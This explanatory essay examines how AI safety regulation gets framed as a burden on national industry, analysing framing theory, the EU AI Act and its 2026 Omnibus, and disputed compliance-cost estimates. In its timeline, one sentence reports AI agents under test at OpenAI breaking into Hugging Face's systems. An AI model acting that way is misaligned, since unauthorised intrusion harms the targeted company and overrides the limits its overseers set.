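# AI safety regulation framed as a cost to national industry

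## What framing means and which rules are in dispute

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from a hiring program that discriminates against older applicants to catastrophic misuse of a very capable system, or loss of human control over it. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea, California and New York have passed such rules. Much of the political argument about them is over how much firms would have to spend and whether a country that imposes the rules would fall behind countries that do not. In the summer of 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with a law whose title refers to "simplification" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) picked out the phrases "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" from the language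 around the law.

People use the cost frame when they present safety rules mainly as a burden on national industry. Researchers in sociology, political science and communication use the word "frame" more precisely than people do in everyday speech.

### Selection, diagnosis and response

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, reduced a scattered literature to two operations, selection and salience. A person who frames an issue selects some aspects of it and makes them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, which promotes a particular reading of the issue. In a full frame, the speaker defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes moral judgment and recommends a remedy, though Entman adds that a given text may lack some of the four. The speaker's omissions can matter as much as the aspects selected.

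Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same programmes by how many people would die, so that the certain option became 400 deaths, only 22 per cent chose it.

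The two descriptions of the disease programmes were logically equivalent, but rival accounts of an AI rule usually pick out different facts, so the size of the swing in that experiment can't be used to predict the size of any swing over AI. Entman cites a closer parallel from the political scientists Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock. A majority of the public backed the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but a majority backed mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Entman notes that a respondent with strong civil-libertarian convictions might still reject testing under the public-health wording.

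Sociologists who study protest movements divide a frame differently. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, distinguish, as they did in 1988, between diagnostic framing, which identifies a problem and whoever is to blame for it, and prognostic framing, which proposes a solution. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, rephrases these as questions about what the problem is, who or what is to blame, and what should be done. "Diagnosis" and "response" are simpler names for the two parts. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, apply the same division to speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Benford and Snow list a further task, motivational framing, by which activists persuade supporters to act.

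### One testing duty, written twice

An invented example shows the parts at work. Suppose that a legislature obliges makers of hiring software to submit each new product to an outside laboratory, which tests it for discrimination. A minister could describe the duty in this way:

> From January, makers of hiring software must pay an outside laboratory to test each new product, and wait three months for the result, before they can sell it.

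A colleague could put it differently:

> From January, no employer can buy new hiring software until an outside laboratory has checked whether it rejects qualified applicants because of their age or sex.

Both sentences are true of the same law, but only the minister mentions the fee and the three months, and only the colleague mentions the applicants. A listener would gather from the minister that the problem is expense and delay caused by the legislature. The obvious responses are to postpone the duty, exempt small firms or drop the test. The same listener would gather from the colleague that untested software turns away qualified people, and the obvious response is to enforce the test, or perhaps to extend it to products already on sale. Neither speaker recommends anything, but each description of the problem suggests a response. This fits the research that Benford and Snow review, in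 which the way a movement identifies a problem tends to narrow the solutions its members find reasonable.

The minister can present a cost to some firms as a handicap for the country by adding "while foreign rivals can sell theirs at once". Whether the country is actually at a disadvantage is an economic question that wording can't settle.

People can also disagree strongly within a frame. Entman recalls that in the American debate before the Gulf War, politicians argued over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed to leave out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Legislators could likewise fight over whether to postpone the software test by one year or two without mentioning an applicant. A single word can help keep a debate within such limits. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted,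 anyone who uses another risks losing credibility with the audience. "Simplification" works somewhat like this in Brussels. According to *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, an article from Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which has ties to the Green party, more than 120 civil society groups refused the word when the European Commission proposed its wider package of digital amendments. They used a counter-frame, a rival presentation of the same issue, and wrote instead of "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history".

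### Arguments, lies and interests

A critic can attack an argument's premises or its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that a test costs 200,000 euros, that a firm with ten employees cannot pay that, and that small firms should therefore be exempt. A critic who replies that the test costs only 20,000 euros may defeat the argument but stays within the cost frame, because the debate is still about what the firm pays. This is one reason better numbers may fail to end such disputes. *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (Rein and Schon, 1991) describes stubborn policy controversies, such as those over nuclear arms and welfare, that evidence seldom resolves. In its account, the participants build the problem itself out of facts, values, theories and interests together, so they disagree even about the nature of their disagreement.

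A person can use the cost frame without lying, and every figure in the minister's sentence could be correct. An inflated estimate of the laboratory's fee would be false, but correcting it would leave the frame unchanged. Benford and Snow count "empirical credibility" among the sources of a frame's appeal, meaning that an audience can point to events that seem to support the frame, whether or not its claim is true. If a company withdraws a product from Europe and blames the AI Act, the cost frame gains credibility even if the Act was not the reason.

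Interests partly explain who talks about cost. A company that would pay for the test has an obvious motive to emphasize the price. Its managers may also believe what they say, since they see the laboratory's invoice but not the rejected applicants. Scholars disagree about how intentional framing is. Braun, in *Between representation and narration*, takes Entman to describe a deliberate, manipulative strategy. That seems too strong, because Entman's own text allows for "conscious or unconscious framing judgments". Braun also quotes a later definition by Schön and Rein, who describe frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation". On that view, speakers may hardly notice that they have a frame. A researcher who finds the cost frame in a speech therefore cannot yet infer the speaker's motives or the speech's effect. Entman warns that a frame present in a text may not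 influence its audience.

The term "cost frame" applies only where the burden on national industry dominates the account. A regulator who compares the price of the test with the number of wrongful rejections it would prevent is discussing cost without using that frame.

### Two kinds of safety rule

The phrase "AI safety regulation" covers two sets of duties that differ in whom they bind and what they guard against.

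Frontier duties apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators wrote them to address severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will do, lawmakers often identify these models by the computation used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and few companies train models above it. Covered developers must typically publish a plan for managing severe risks and report dangerous incidents to the authorities.

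Even simple software can carry high-risk duties, because they depend on how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists programs that sort CVs, score exams or decide who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) adds tools that allocate tasks or support dismissals. It notes that under the Commission's draft guidance, an employer cannot count on escaping the category by having a human sign the final decision, because what matters is the system's actual influence on the outcome. The people affected, such as job applicants or patients, may never use the system themselves. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists those whom the Act covers, namely providers (the Act's word for developers), deployers, importers and distributors. The rules can therefore apply to a bank that buys a credit-scoring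 program as well as to the company that wrote it.

The benefits of regulating hiring software are easier to measure than those of frontier duties. An auditor can count how often a hiring program wrongly rejects people and compare that with the price of testing. Frontier duties guard against events that are rare or have never happened, so any estimate of their benefit depends on contested probabilities, while developers have to pay for compliance now. But a frontier developer can usually spread that expense over large revenues, unlike a ten-person company that makes hiring software.

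People who use the cost frame often treat the two kinds of rule as one. In a firm's budget, a bias test and a report on catastrophic risk are both compliance costs, meaning money the firm would not have spent without the rule. Legislators in the EU and South Korea also put both kinds of duty into one statute. National rivalry also encourages this, because every rule looks like an obstacle to people who care only about who wins. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an American debate that quickly divides between those who want to remove all barriers to AI and those who put safety first, and in which talk of a winner-takes-all race marginalizes cautious voices. The paper's own scoring method, however, treats "safety & security" and "civil & human rights" as separate policy goals.

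President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws grouped different kinds of rules together. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the administration complained that state laws were inconsistent and hindered innovation. That complaint was broad enough to cover both transparency rules and limits on automated decisions, although the order exempted some subjects, such as child safety. Defenders of regulation also group different issues together. The foundation's own article discusses both the pollution around data centres and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about human control under the heading of deregulation.

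The confusion leads to bad inferences in both directions. A small hiring-software firm's expenses are not evidence against California's frontier law, because that law does not apply to the firm. Doubt that AI could ever cause a catastrophe is not, by itself, a reason to stop testing hiring software.

### The laws themselves

Five laws recur in the debates. The European and Korean acts contain both kinds of duty, while the Californian and New York laws contain only frontier duties. Japan's law mainly commits the government to promoting AI, and it is a useful comparison because it imposes no fines.

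| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems; developers of general-purpose models | Risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses; documentation of general-purpose models, with risk assessment for the most capable | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Partly in force; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
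| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Firms that develop AI or offer products and services built on it | Tell users about high-impact and generative AI; manage the risks of high-impact AI and of the largest models | 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models, with fuller duties above 500 million dollars in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 1 million dollars per violation | In force since January 2026 |
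| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 million dollars, or 3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Japan, AI promotion act (2025) | National and local government, research bodies, businesses that develop or use AI | Government draws up an AI plan; businesses cooperate with public measures | None | In force |

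A maximum penalty is a poor guide to compliance cost, because a firm that obeys the law pays no fine but still pays for its tests and documents. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European ceiling of 35 million euros or 7 per cent applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Breaches of the Act's high-risk duties carry a lower ceiling of 15 million euros or 3 per cent.

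In 2026 the EU postponed only part of the AI Act. The amending law, which most people call the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but kept them in the text. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* tells companies to treat the delay as extra time to prepare. Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Legislators also added prohibitions, including one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for that ban.

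In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI, and in November the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on frontier risks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned the Commission in a report that Europe was losing the race for innovation to the United States and China. In January 2025 the Commission responded with a Competitiveness Compass, a programme for carrying out Draghi's recommendations, and President Trump revoked Biden's order. California and New York nevertheless enacted their frontier laws later that year, while Trump moved against state regulation in December. South Korea's act took effect in January 2026. The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June, and it entered into force on 27 July,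 six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. That same month, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Raposo, who considers the AI Act too demanding, thinks Brussels used the Omnibus to make mostly cosmetic changes and buy itself time.

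## What safety rules cost firms and how the estimates are made

When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it published an estimate of how much firms would save. An opponent of the draft AI Act had estimated that law's cost to firms four years earlier. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know what its author counted as a cost.

### What counts as a compliance cost

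A firm's compliance cost is only the spending a rule adds. Suppose a maker of hiring software already spends 15,000 euros a year checking its product for bias, and a new law requires checks that cost 40,000 a year in total. The compliance cost is 25,000 euros a year. Analysts call the first 15,000 "business as usual", and they have to guess at it, because once the law is in force nobody can observe what the firm would have spent without it.

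Many of the European figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study separates administrative burdens, which come from duties to record or hand over information, from substantive costs, which come from changing the product or how a firm makes it, for example by buying more representative training data.

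They also separate one-off from recurring costs. Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, gave them the example of a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system (written procedures for how it designs, tests and documents its products). The firm would spend between 193,000 and 330,050 euros once to set up a system and take one product through assessment, then 71,400 euros a year, mostly on one person's salary. Using the low estimate, an advocate could accurately quote either 264,400 euros for the first year or an average of 110,000 euros a year over five years.

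The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A three-month wait for a laboratory's result on a product that would earn 50,000 euros a month costs the hiring-software firm 150,000 euros if its customers buy from a rival, but very little if they wait. Renda and colleagues call delayed market entry "a major opportunity cost" but don't estimate it. They also leave out legal fees, which vary too much from product to product, although a start-up association told them that small firms often have to buy outside legal advice.

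Some of that advice is about whether a rule applies at all. In The Parliament Magazine's *Q&A* on the Omnibus, the interviewee said that companies now worry less about the cost of following rules than about authorities interpreting them differently. Overlapping laws also make costs harder to measure. IO+'s *Regulate to compete* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the software company Salesforce, who said that one cybersecurity incident can trigger duties under the EU's data protection law, its AI Act and its cybersecurity directive. The hours her colleagues spend on such an incident are a real expense, but an analyst who attributes all of them to each law counts them three times.

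### The standard cost model

The usual method for estimating such costs is the standard cost model, which originated in the Netherlands as a way to measure paperwork. An analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates for a "normally efficient business", estimates the time each task takes, multiplies the hours by a wage, adds anything the firm must buy from outside, and subtracts what it already spends. The last step is to multiply by the number of cases:

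total cost = (hours × wage + purchases − existing spending) × number of cases

Renda and colleagues applied this method to five requirements from an earlier Commission White Paper, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They took the times from a German government table that assigns minutes to standard office activities by complexity. They estimated that an average system would need 5,180.5 minutes of work on training data and 20,581.5 minutes, or about 343 hours, on all five requirements. At 32 euros an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, that comes to 10,977 euros. They added 5,000 euros for security testing, 500 for extra data and 12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, for a total of 29,277 euros a year.

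They had no count of the AI systems in Europe to multiply this by, so they defined an "AI unit" as 170,000 euros' worth of AI, roughly the price of one customised system. The 29,277 euros is 17.22 per cent of that. They calculated the number of units by dividing European spending on AI by 170,000 euros. The higher of two market forecasts put European spending at 66.3 billion euros for 2025, or about 390,000 units. If every unit had to meet the requirements in full, the cost for that year would be 11.4 billion euros.

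The result is sensitive to the inputs. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought a wage of 32 euros was far too low for people who work on AI. Doubling the wage, with everything else unchanged, would raise the 17 per cent to about 31 per cent. The authors called it "almost futile" to estimate the one-off cost to the whole economy before the requirements and testing standards were settled, and concentrated on recurring costs.

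### The 31 billion euros

Renda and colleagues reviewed 408 position papers from the public consultation on the White Paper and found that up to 84 per cent did not explicitly mention costs. After the study came out in April 2021, the legal news service DataGuidance reported in a headline that compliance would cost "17% of total AI investment costs". In the study, 17 per cent was the cost for a system that had to meet all five requirements and whose maker was not already doing any of the required work.

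In July 2021, Mueller wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. His employer, the Center for Data Innovation, belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Headlines gave the sum in dollars, as in ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). Razis, of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the Act would consume "as much as 17% of AI investment in Europe".

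The CEPS researchers replied in September, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment between 2021 and 2025, though the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had not subtracted the cost of what firms already did. The study's own yearly figures support this. Their totals for the EU over those five years are as follows.

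| What the total assumes | Billion euros, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, nothing subtracted | 31.3 |
| All AI systems, existing practice subtracted | 24.2 |
| 10% of systems, existing practice subtracted | 2.4 |
| The same, plus certification by an outside body | 4.4 |
| 10% of systems, existing practice subtracted, lower market forecast, no certification | 1.0 |

Subtracting the cost of what firms already do removes less than a quarter of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many systems are high-risk. Renda and colleagues had assumed 10 per cent and admitted that the true proportion was unknown. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent. Mueller told Tech Monitor that 10 per cent was arbitrary, and that the sectors the draft listed as high-risk made up as much as 35 per cent of the economy. CEPS replied that the draft covered only particular uses within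 those sectors, such as education systems that assess students or decide who gets in. CEPS had the better reading of the draft, and even 35 per cent of the top row is about 11 billion euros, far less than 31 billion. In *More Than Meets The AI*, published that December, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the draft's definition of AI was broad enough to cover a great deal of ordinary software.

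Mueller's objection to subtracting business as usual is stronger than his arithmetic. The Commission had said that companies must make their products accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller asked why, if that was true, the law was needed. An analyst who subtracts existing practice from the cost of a law should also subtract it from the benefit, because the law doesn't change that practice. The Commission answered that people's rights and safety cannot depend on the goodwill of companies. This justifies binding the firms that don't already do the work, but those firms pay the full 17 per cent.

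The two sides also disagreed about the costs for small firms. Mueller said in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small business with a turnover of 10 million euros would face costs of up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profits. That is the top of Cobbaert's range for a firm with 100 employees, including the first year's running costs. For a firm with 50 employees, the limit that Mueller's report used for a small business, Renda and colleagues gave a maximum of 319,000 euros. The Commission called this kind of case "truly exceptional". According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to count the price of a quality management system, because most companies making AI already had one. The Commission's contractors, however, wrote that small and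 medium-sized firms were less likely to have one.

The 31 billion euro total was too low in one respect, because the top row contains no certification fees, which Renda and colleagues put at 16,800 to 23,000 euros per system. Nobody can now test these forecasts against the outcome, because the high-risk duties still don't apply. Firms owed nothing under them in the years that Mueller added up, although some will have spent money preparing.

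### Savings announced in 2025, and figures from industry

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projects that changes to the AI Act would save firms about 297.2 to 433.2 million euros. Four years earlier, the Commission had called Mueller's cost estimates for the same law "largely overstated". The proposal does not specify the period for the savings, but it may be a year, since the trade publication eeNews Europe reported that simpler documentation for smaller companies alone would save 225 million euros annually. The Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis and published no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. An accompanying staff document often builds on the assessment made for the original Act, so the Commission may have reused some assumptions from 2021.

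Much larger sums appeared the same day, because the changes to the AI Act were part of a wider package on data, cybersecurity and AI. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised savings of up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) gave a figure of 6.055 billion, based on the supporting documents. The Commission also expected 150 billion euros a year from "business wallets", a digital tool for companies' dealings with the authorities, but only if every company adopts them.

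Bonini (2025) reported that changes to the AI Act would save businesses 5 billion euros, and then that the saving would be at least 5 billion "a year". The Commission had written "up to" 5 billion for the whole package, over several years. Writers had also dropped the conditions from a cost estimate in 2021, so hostility to regulation can't be the whole explanation, and headlines have little room for conditions.

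The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects of the package could outweigh the savings. The criticism of the method is fair, because an estimate of saved paperwork omits any harm that untested systems do to people during the delay.

American industry groups sometimes complain about the cost of AI rules without estimating it. Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, testified to Congress for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members would pay for such rules. He warned of an "excessive compliance burden" from the EU's AI Act and said state laws such as Colorado's would complicate compliance for firms operating across the country. His testimony gives figures for transatlantic trade ($9.5 trillion) and American private investment in AI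 ($109.1 billion in 2024), but none for the burden itself. Those figures show how much business might be at stake, not how much compliance would cost. An estimate for the state laws would also have to avoid double counting, since a developer can probably use much of the same safety framework in California and New York.

Researchers can survey start-ups about their costs, but the answers depend on which firms they ask and what they ask about. For DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), researchers interviewed nine European start-ups and small companies in spring 2023, when the Act was still a draft. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, had picked all nine from the nominees for its own award. Such interviews can reveal kinds of expense that an official would overlook, but researchers can't estimate a European average from nine firms selected this way.

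Larger surveys also produce conflicting figures. Renda and colleagues collected several on what small and medium-sized firms had spent complying with the EU's data protection law. In one, nine out of ten small firms in Dublin had spent about 5,000 euros, while in another, 74 per cent had spent more than 100,000 dollars. The gap suggests that the surveys counted different things or reached very different firms.

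### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Imagine a firm of ten people with revenue of 1.5 million euros a year. It sells one high-risk product, a program that ranks job applicants, and has no quality management system. For a firm of this kind Renda and colleagues split the cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the staff:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

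For a firm with ten employees, the formula gives a compliance cost of between 177,000 and 252,000 euros in the first year. At 200,000 euros, the firm would spend 13 per cent of its revenue on compliance. In later years, at 71,400 euros, it would spend almost 5 per cent. A large developer with revenue of 10 billion euros that paid the same 200,000 would spend 0.002 per cent. Even if its product were complicated enough to cost a hundred times as much, the share would be 0.2 per cent.

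The estimate for the small firm is probably too high. Renda and colleagues assume that even the smallest company hires a full-time person to look after the system, which would give this ten-person firm an eleventh employee for a single product. The AI Act also lets small firms set up a quality management system suited to their size. Even if adjusting for both halved the bill, the firm would still pay nearly 7 per cent of its revenue.

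Suppose the firm belongs to an industry with 1,000 similar small companies and ten large developers. If a hundred of the small companies and all ten large ones sell one high-risk product each, at a cost of 200,000 euros per company, the total is 22 million euros, about 0.02 per cent of the industry's revenue of 101.5 billion. A founder who complains of losing 13 per cent and a minister who answers that the cost is negligible can both be right. The founder's complaint is a good argument for helping small firms, but a weak one for releasing the ten large developers from the same duty. To help small firms, participants in the workshop for the 2021 study suggested shared platforms for quality systems, and some pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for such firms.

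A low total compliance cost can also hide the harm done when firms withdraw products. Renda and colleagues note that the total would fall if firms stopped making regulated systems altogether, as some of those they interviewed said they might. If fifty of the hundred small companies gave up their high-risk products, spending on compliance would fall from 22 million to 12 million euros, but employers would have fifty fewer products to choose from. The compliance total does not show whether such exits add up to a national loss.

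The 17 per cent estimate does not apply to frontier developers. The 2021 study looked at a customised business system and assumed that compliance costs rise in line with the price of the AI. For a model that costs a billion euros to train, that would mean more than 170 million euros a year for documents, tests and oversight. But using several thousand times as much computation does not mean a developer needs several thousand times as many documents. If it employed 50 people at 200,000 euros each to write its safety framework, run tests and report incidents, it would spend 10 million euros a year, or 1 per cent of the cost of training. These salaries and staff numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any delay to a release, which could cost a company with large revenues more than the staff.

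### Why the benefits seldom have a figure

Renda and colleagues devote the first part of their study to harm, including discrimination, wrongful decisions by public authorities and unsafe products. They describe this harm in words but present compliance costs in tables, in euros. The standard cost model encourages this difference because it has no step for estimating what a rule achieves.

The costs of safety rules are also easier to measure than the benefits. A firm has invoices and time sheets for its tests, whereas an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it, and a rejection that a test prevents leaves no record. Even a researcher who could count the rejections would have to put a value on each. Lost wages are one measure, but they leave out the insult of being turned away for one's age or sex. For frontier duties, there is also disagreement over how likely a catastrophe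 is.

When a debate is about money, people easily treat a benefit without a figure as zero. This happened in 2021, when the Commission's spokesperson told Tech Monitor that the Act would bring legal certainty, public trust and a better reputation for European products, but gave no figure for any of them. Mueller replied that there was no evidence of the "trust gap" the Act was supposed to close. He could dismiss the benefits in a sentence, while the Commission had to dispute his cost estimates figure by figure. The Omnibus proposal is lopsided in the opposite direction. It gives the savings in euros but no figure for lost protection, because it declares that the changes are "not expected to modify" the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

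A legislator who does not know the benefit of a rule can still calculate how large it would have to be to cover the cost. If a wrongful rejection costs an applicant 4,000 euros in lost pay, a test that costs 200,000 euros covers its cost once it prevents 50 of them, and an auditor can judge whether 50 is plausible for a program that screens 100,000 people. For the frontier developer that spends 10 million euros a year to prevent a disaster that would cost 100 billion, the duties break even if they lower the yearly chance of the disaster by one in 10,000. No auditor can check that number, but supporters and opponents of the duties could state whether they believe it.

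## Whether costs to firms become a national loss

A 200,000-euro test makes a hiring-software firm poorer by 200,000 euros, but it may cost the country much less. The laboratory that earns the fee may be a domestic business, and a domestic rival may pick up any customers the firm loses. Anyone who says that a rule damages national industry has to get from the firm's bill to a loss for the country. Politicians rarely spell out the steps, which are roughly these:

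1. The rule imposes material costs on firms.
2. The costs fall harder on domestic firms than on their foreign rivals.
3. Firms respond by investing, innovating or locating elsewhere.
4. The country loses more in this way than it gains from the harm the rule prevents.
5. Relaxing the rule would recover the loss.

Comparing domestic firms with foreign ones turns a complaint that a rule costs more than it is worth into a complaint about national industry. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). He left out most of the steps between a cost to firms and a national loss.

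### Which firms carry the burden

The costs are clearly material for a small company with one high-risk product and no compliance staff. Uncertainty adds to them, and Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, urged the EU to shorten as far as possible the period in which firms cannot tell what the AI Act will require. However, Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, points out that the Act leaves most AI systems free of heavy obligations and that serious developers already document and check their products. This is a fair objection to treating the whole industry as regulated.

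Whether domestic firms bear more of the cost than foreign ones depends on how legislators write the rule. Suppose two companies sell hiring software in the same country. One is based there and earns all of its 2 million euros in revenue from local employers. The other is based abroad and earns 2 million euros in the country and 18 million elsewhere. The legislature now requires a test that costs 200,000 euros.

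Suppose the rule binds everyone who sells in the country. Both companies pay 200,000 euros, and the domestic one cannot avoid this by moving its headquarters, because it would still be selling to the same employers. The fee takes 10 per cent of its revenue and only 1 per cent of its rival's, because the rival is larger. A foreign company that was just as small and sold only in this country would also lose 10 per cent.

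Now suppose the rule binds only companies headquartered in the country. The domestic company pays the fee and its foreign rival doesn't, even when both bid for the same local customer. The domestic company must also test any products it exports, while its competitors abroad test nothing. It could avoid the whole fee by moving its headquarters. People seem to have this rule in mind when they say a country is tying its own firms' hands.

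The EU's AI Act mostly resembles the rule for sellers, since it applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever it is based. Heather, testifying to Congress for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the Act's extra burdens hit "American firms, not European", and that lighter duties for small companies might be meant to favour Europeans. He also blamed European regulation for leaving Europe "woefully behind". These views are consistent if the Act also discourages people from founding European companies, as he says it does, or if American developers respond by keeping products out of Europe. But the burden on American developers isn't evidence that European developers are at a disadvantage to them.

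The premise is more plausible for companies that use AI. Once the high-risk duties apply, a German machine-tool maker that screens job applicants with AI will have obligations under the Act. A competitor in Texas that hires only in Texas will have none under it, though the two may be selling to the same factory in Brazil. Screening applicants is presumably a tiny part of the cost of a machine tool, so the handicap should be small. It would be larger for a firm whose main product depends on a regulated use of AI, such as an online lender, if that firm also competed abroad.

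### Whether firms invest or move elsewhere

Most of the measured evidence on how firms respond comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They concluded that, whatever the law did for privacy, it caused a substantial loss of innovation.

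The legal scholar Anu Bradford discusses this study in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), an article otherwise sceptical of such claims. Bradford accepts that the GDPR imposed real costs on small companies, but notes that more apps need not mean more innovation, because some only copy others. The objection weakens the study but does not refute it, because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, and a law that halves the number of attempts probably also prevents some good ones.

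Jian Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. In a 2018 working version, they estimated that the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week, relative to the United States, and that the average deal raised 39.6 per cent less. These effects are large, but the study covers only the short run. The comparison also overstates the EU's loss if investment moved to the United States. If an investor moves a million euros from Paris to Boston, the European figure falls and the American figure rises, so the gap between them grows by two million. The EU has still lost investment, which is what critics of regulation claim, but it has lost only one million.

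These results do not transfer easily to AI safety rules. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many businesses need, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to particular uses of AI. Those duties are not yet in force, so a study of investment today could only measure how firms and investors react to rules they expect. A researcher would also have to separate that reaction from the boom in AI investment that began while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Bradford thought in 2024 that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about AI regulation and innovation, and it is still too early to draw them about the high-risk rules.

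Some economists rely on evidence about regulation in general. SUERF's *Why Europe lags behind in high-tech sectors* reports that high-tech sectors received about 17 per cent of business investment in the EU in 2021 and 33 per cent in the United States. It names institutional and regulatory quality, including labour and product market rules, as a key factor. ECIPE (2025), a think tank that favours free trade, argues that restrictions on trade in services slow the spread of digital technology. Both may be right. A law that makes it expensive to dismiss staff could well deter a company from a risky project, but that is not evidence against requiring companies to test hiring software for bias.

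When companies are reported to have left Europe, the reason is often access to capital or something else unrelated to safety rules. Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) describes a company that registered in Delaware because raising capital is much easier in the United States. According to an investor it quotes, only about 18 per cent of European venture capital crosses a border, so a founder in Lisbon or Bucharest may have to move to find money.

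Delayed launches are a more plausible effect of regulation than relocation. A paper on the website of eco, a German internet industry association, gives the example of Spotify, a Swedish company that introduced an AI "DJ" in North America in February 2023. Irish users got it in May and Swedish users in August. Spotify had earlier complained about Europe's fragmented regulation. But the AI Act was not yet law, and EU law alone can't explain why Swedes waited three months longer than the Irish, since both countries are in the EU.

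Even a mistaken belief about regulation can affect investment. Csernatoni, who thinks capital and infrastructure matter far more than rules, concedes that Europe's reputation for strictness deters founders and investors "whether justified or not". If she is right, people who exaggerate the cost of the rules to attract investment may be driving some of it away.

### When a firm's loss is the country's loss

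Suppose a hiring-software company has to remove a popular feature because of a bias test, and its profit falls by 1 million euros a year. A rival gains 600,000 euros of that profit, and employers produce 300,000 euros more because the software no longer turns away good applicants. Leaving aside the value of fair treatment, the country is 100,000 euros worse off if the rival is domestic, a tenth of what the first company lost, and 700,000 euros worse off if the rival is foreign.

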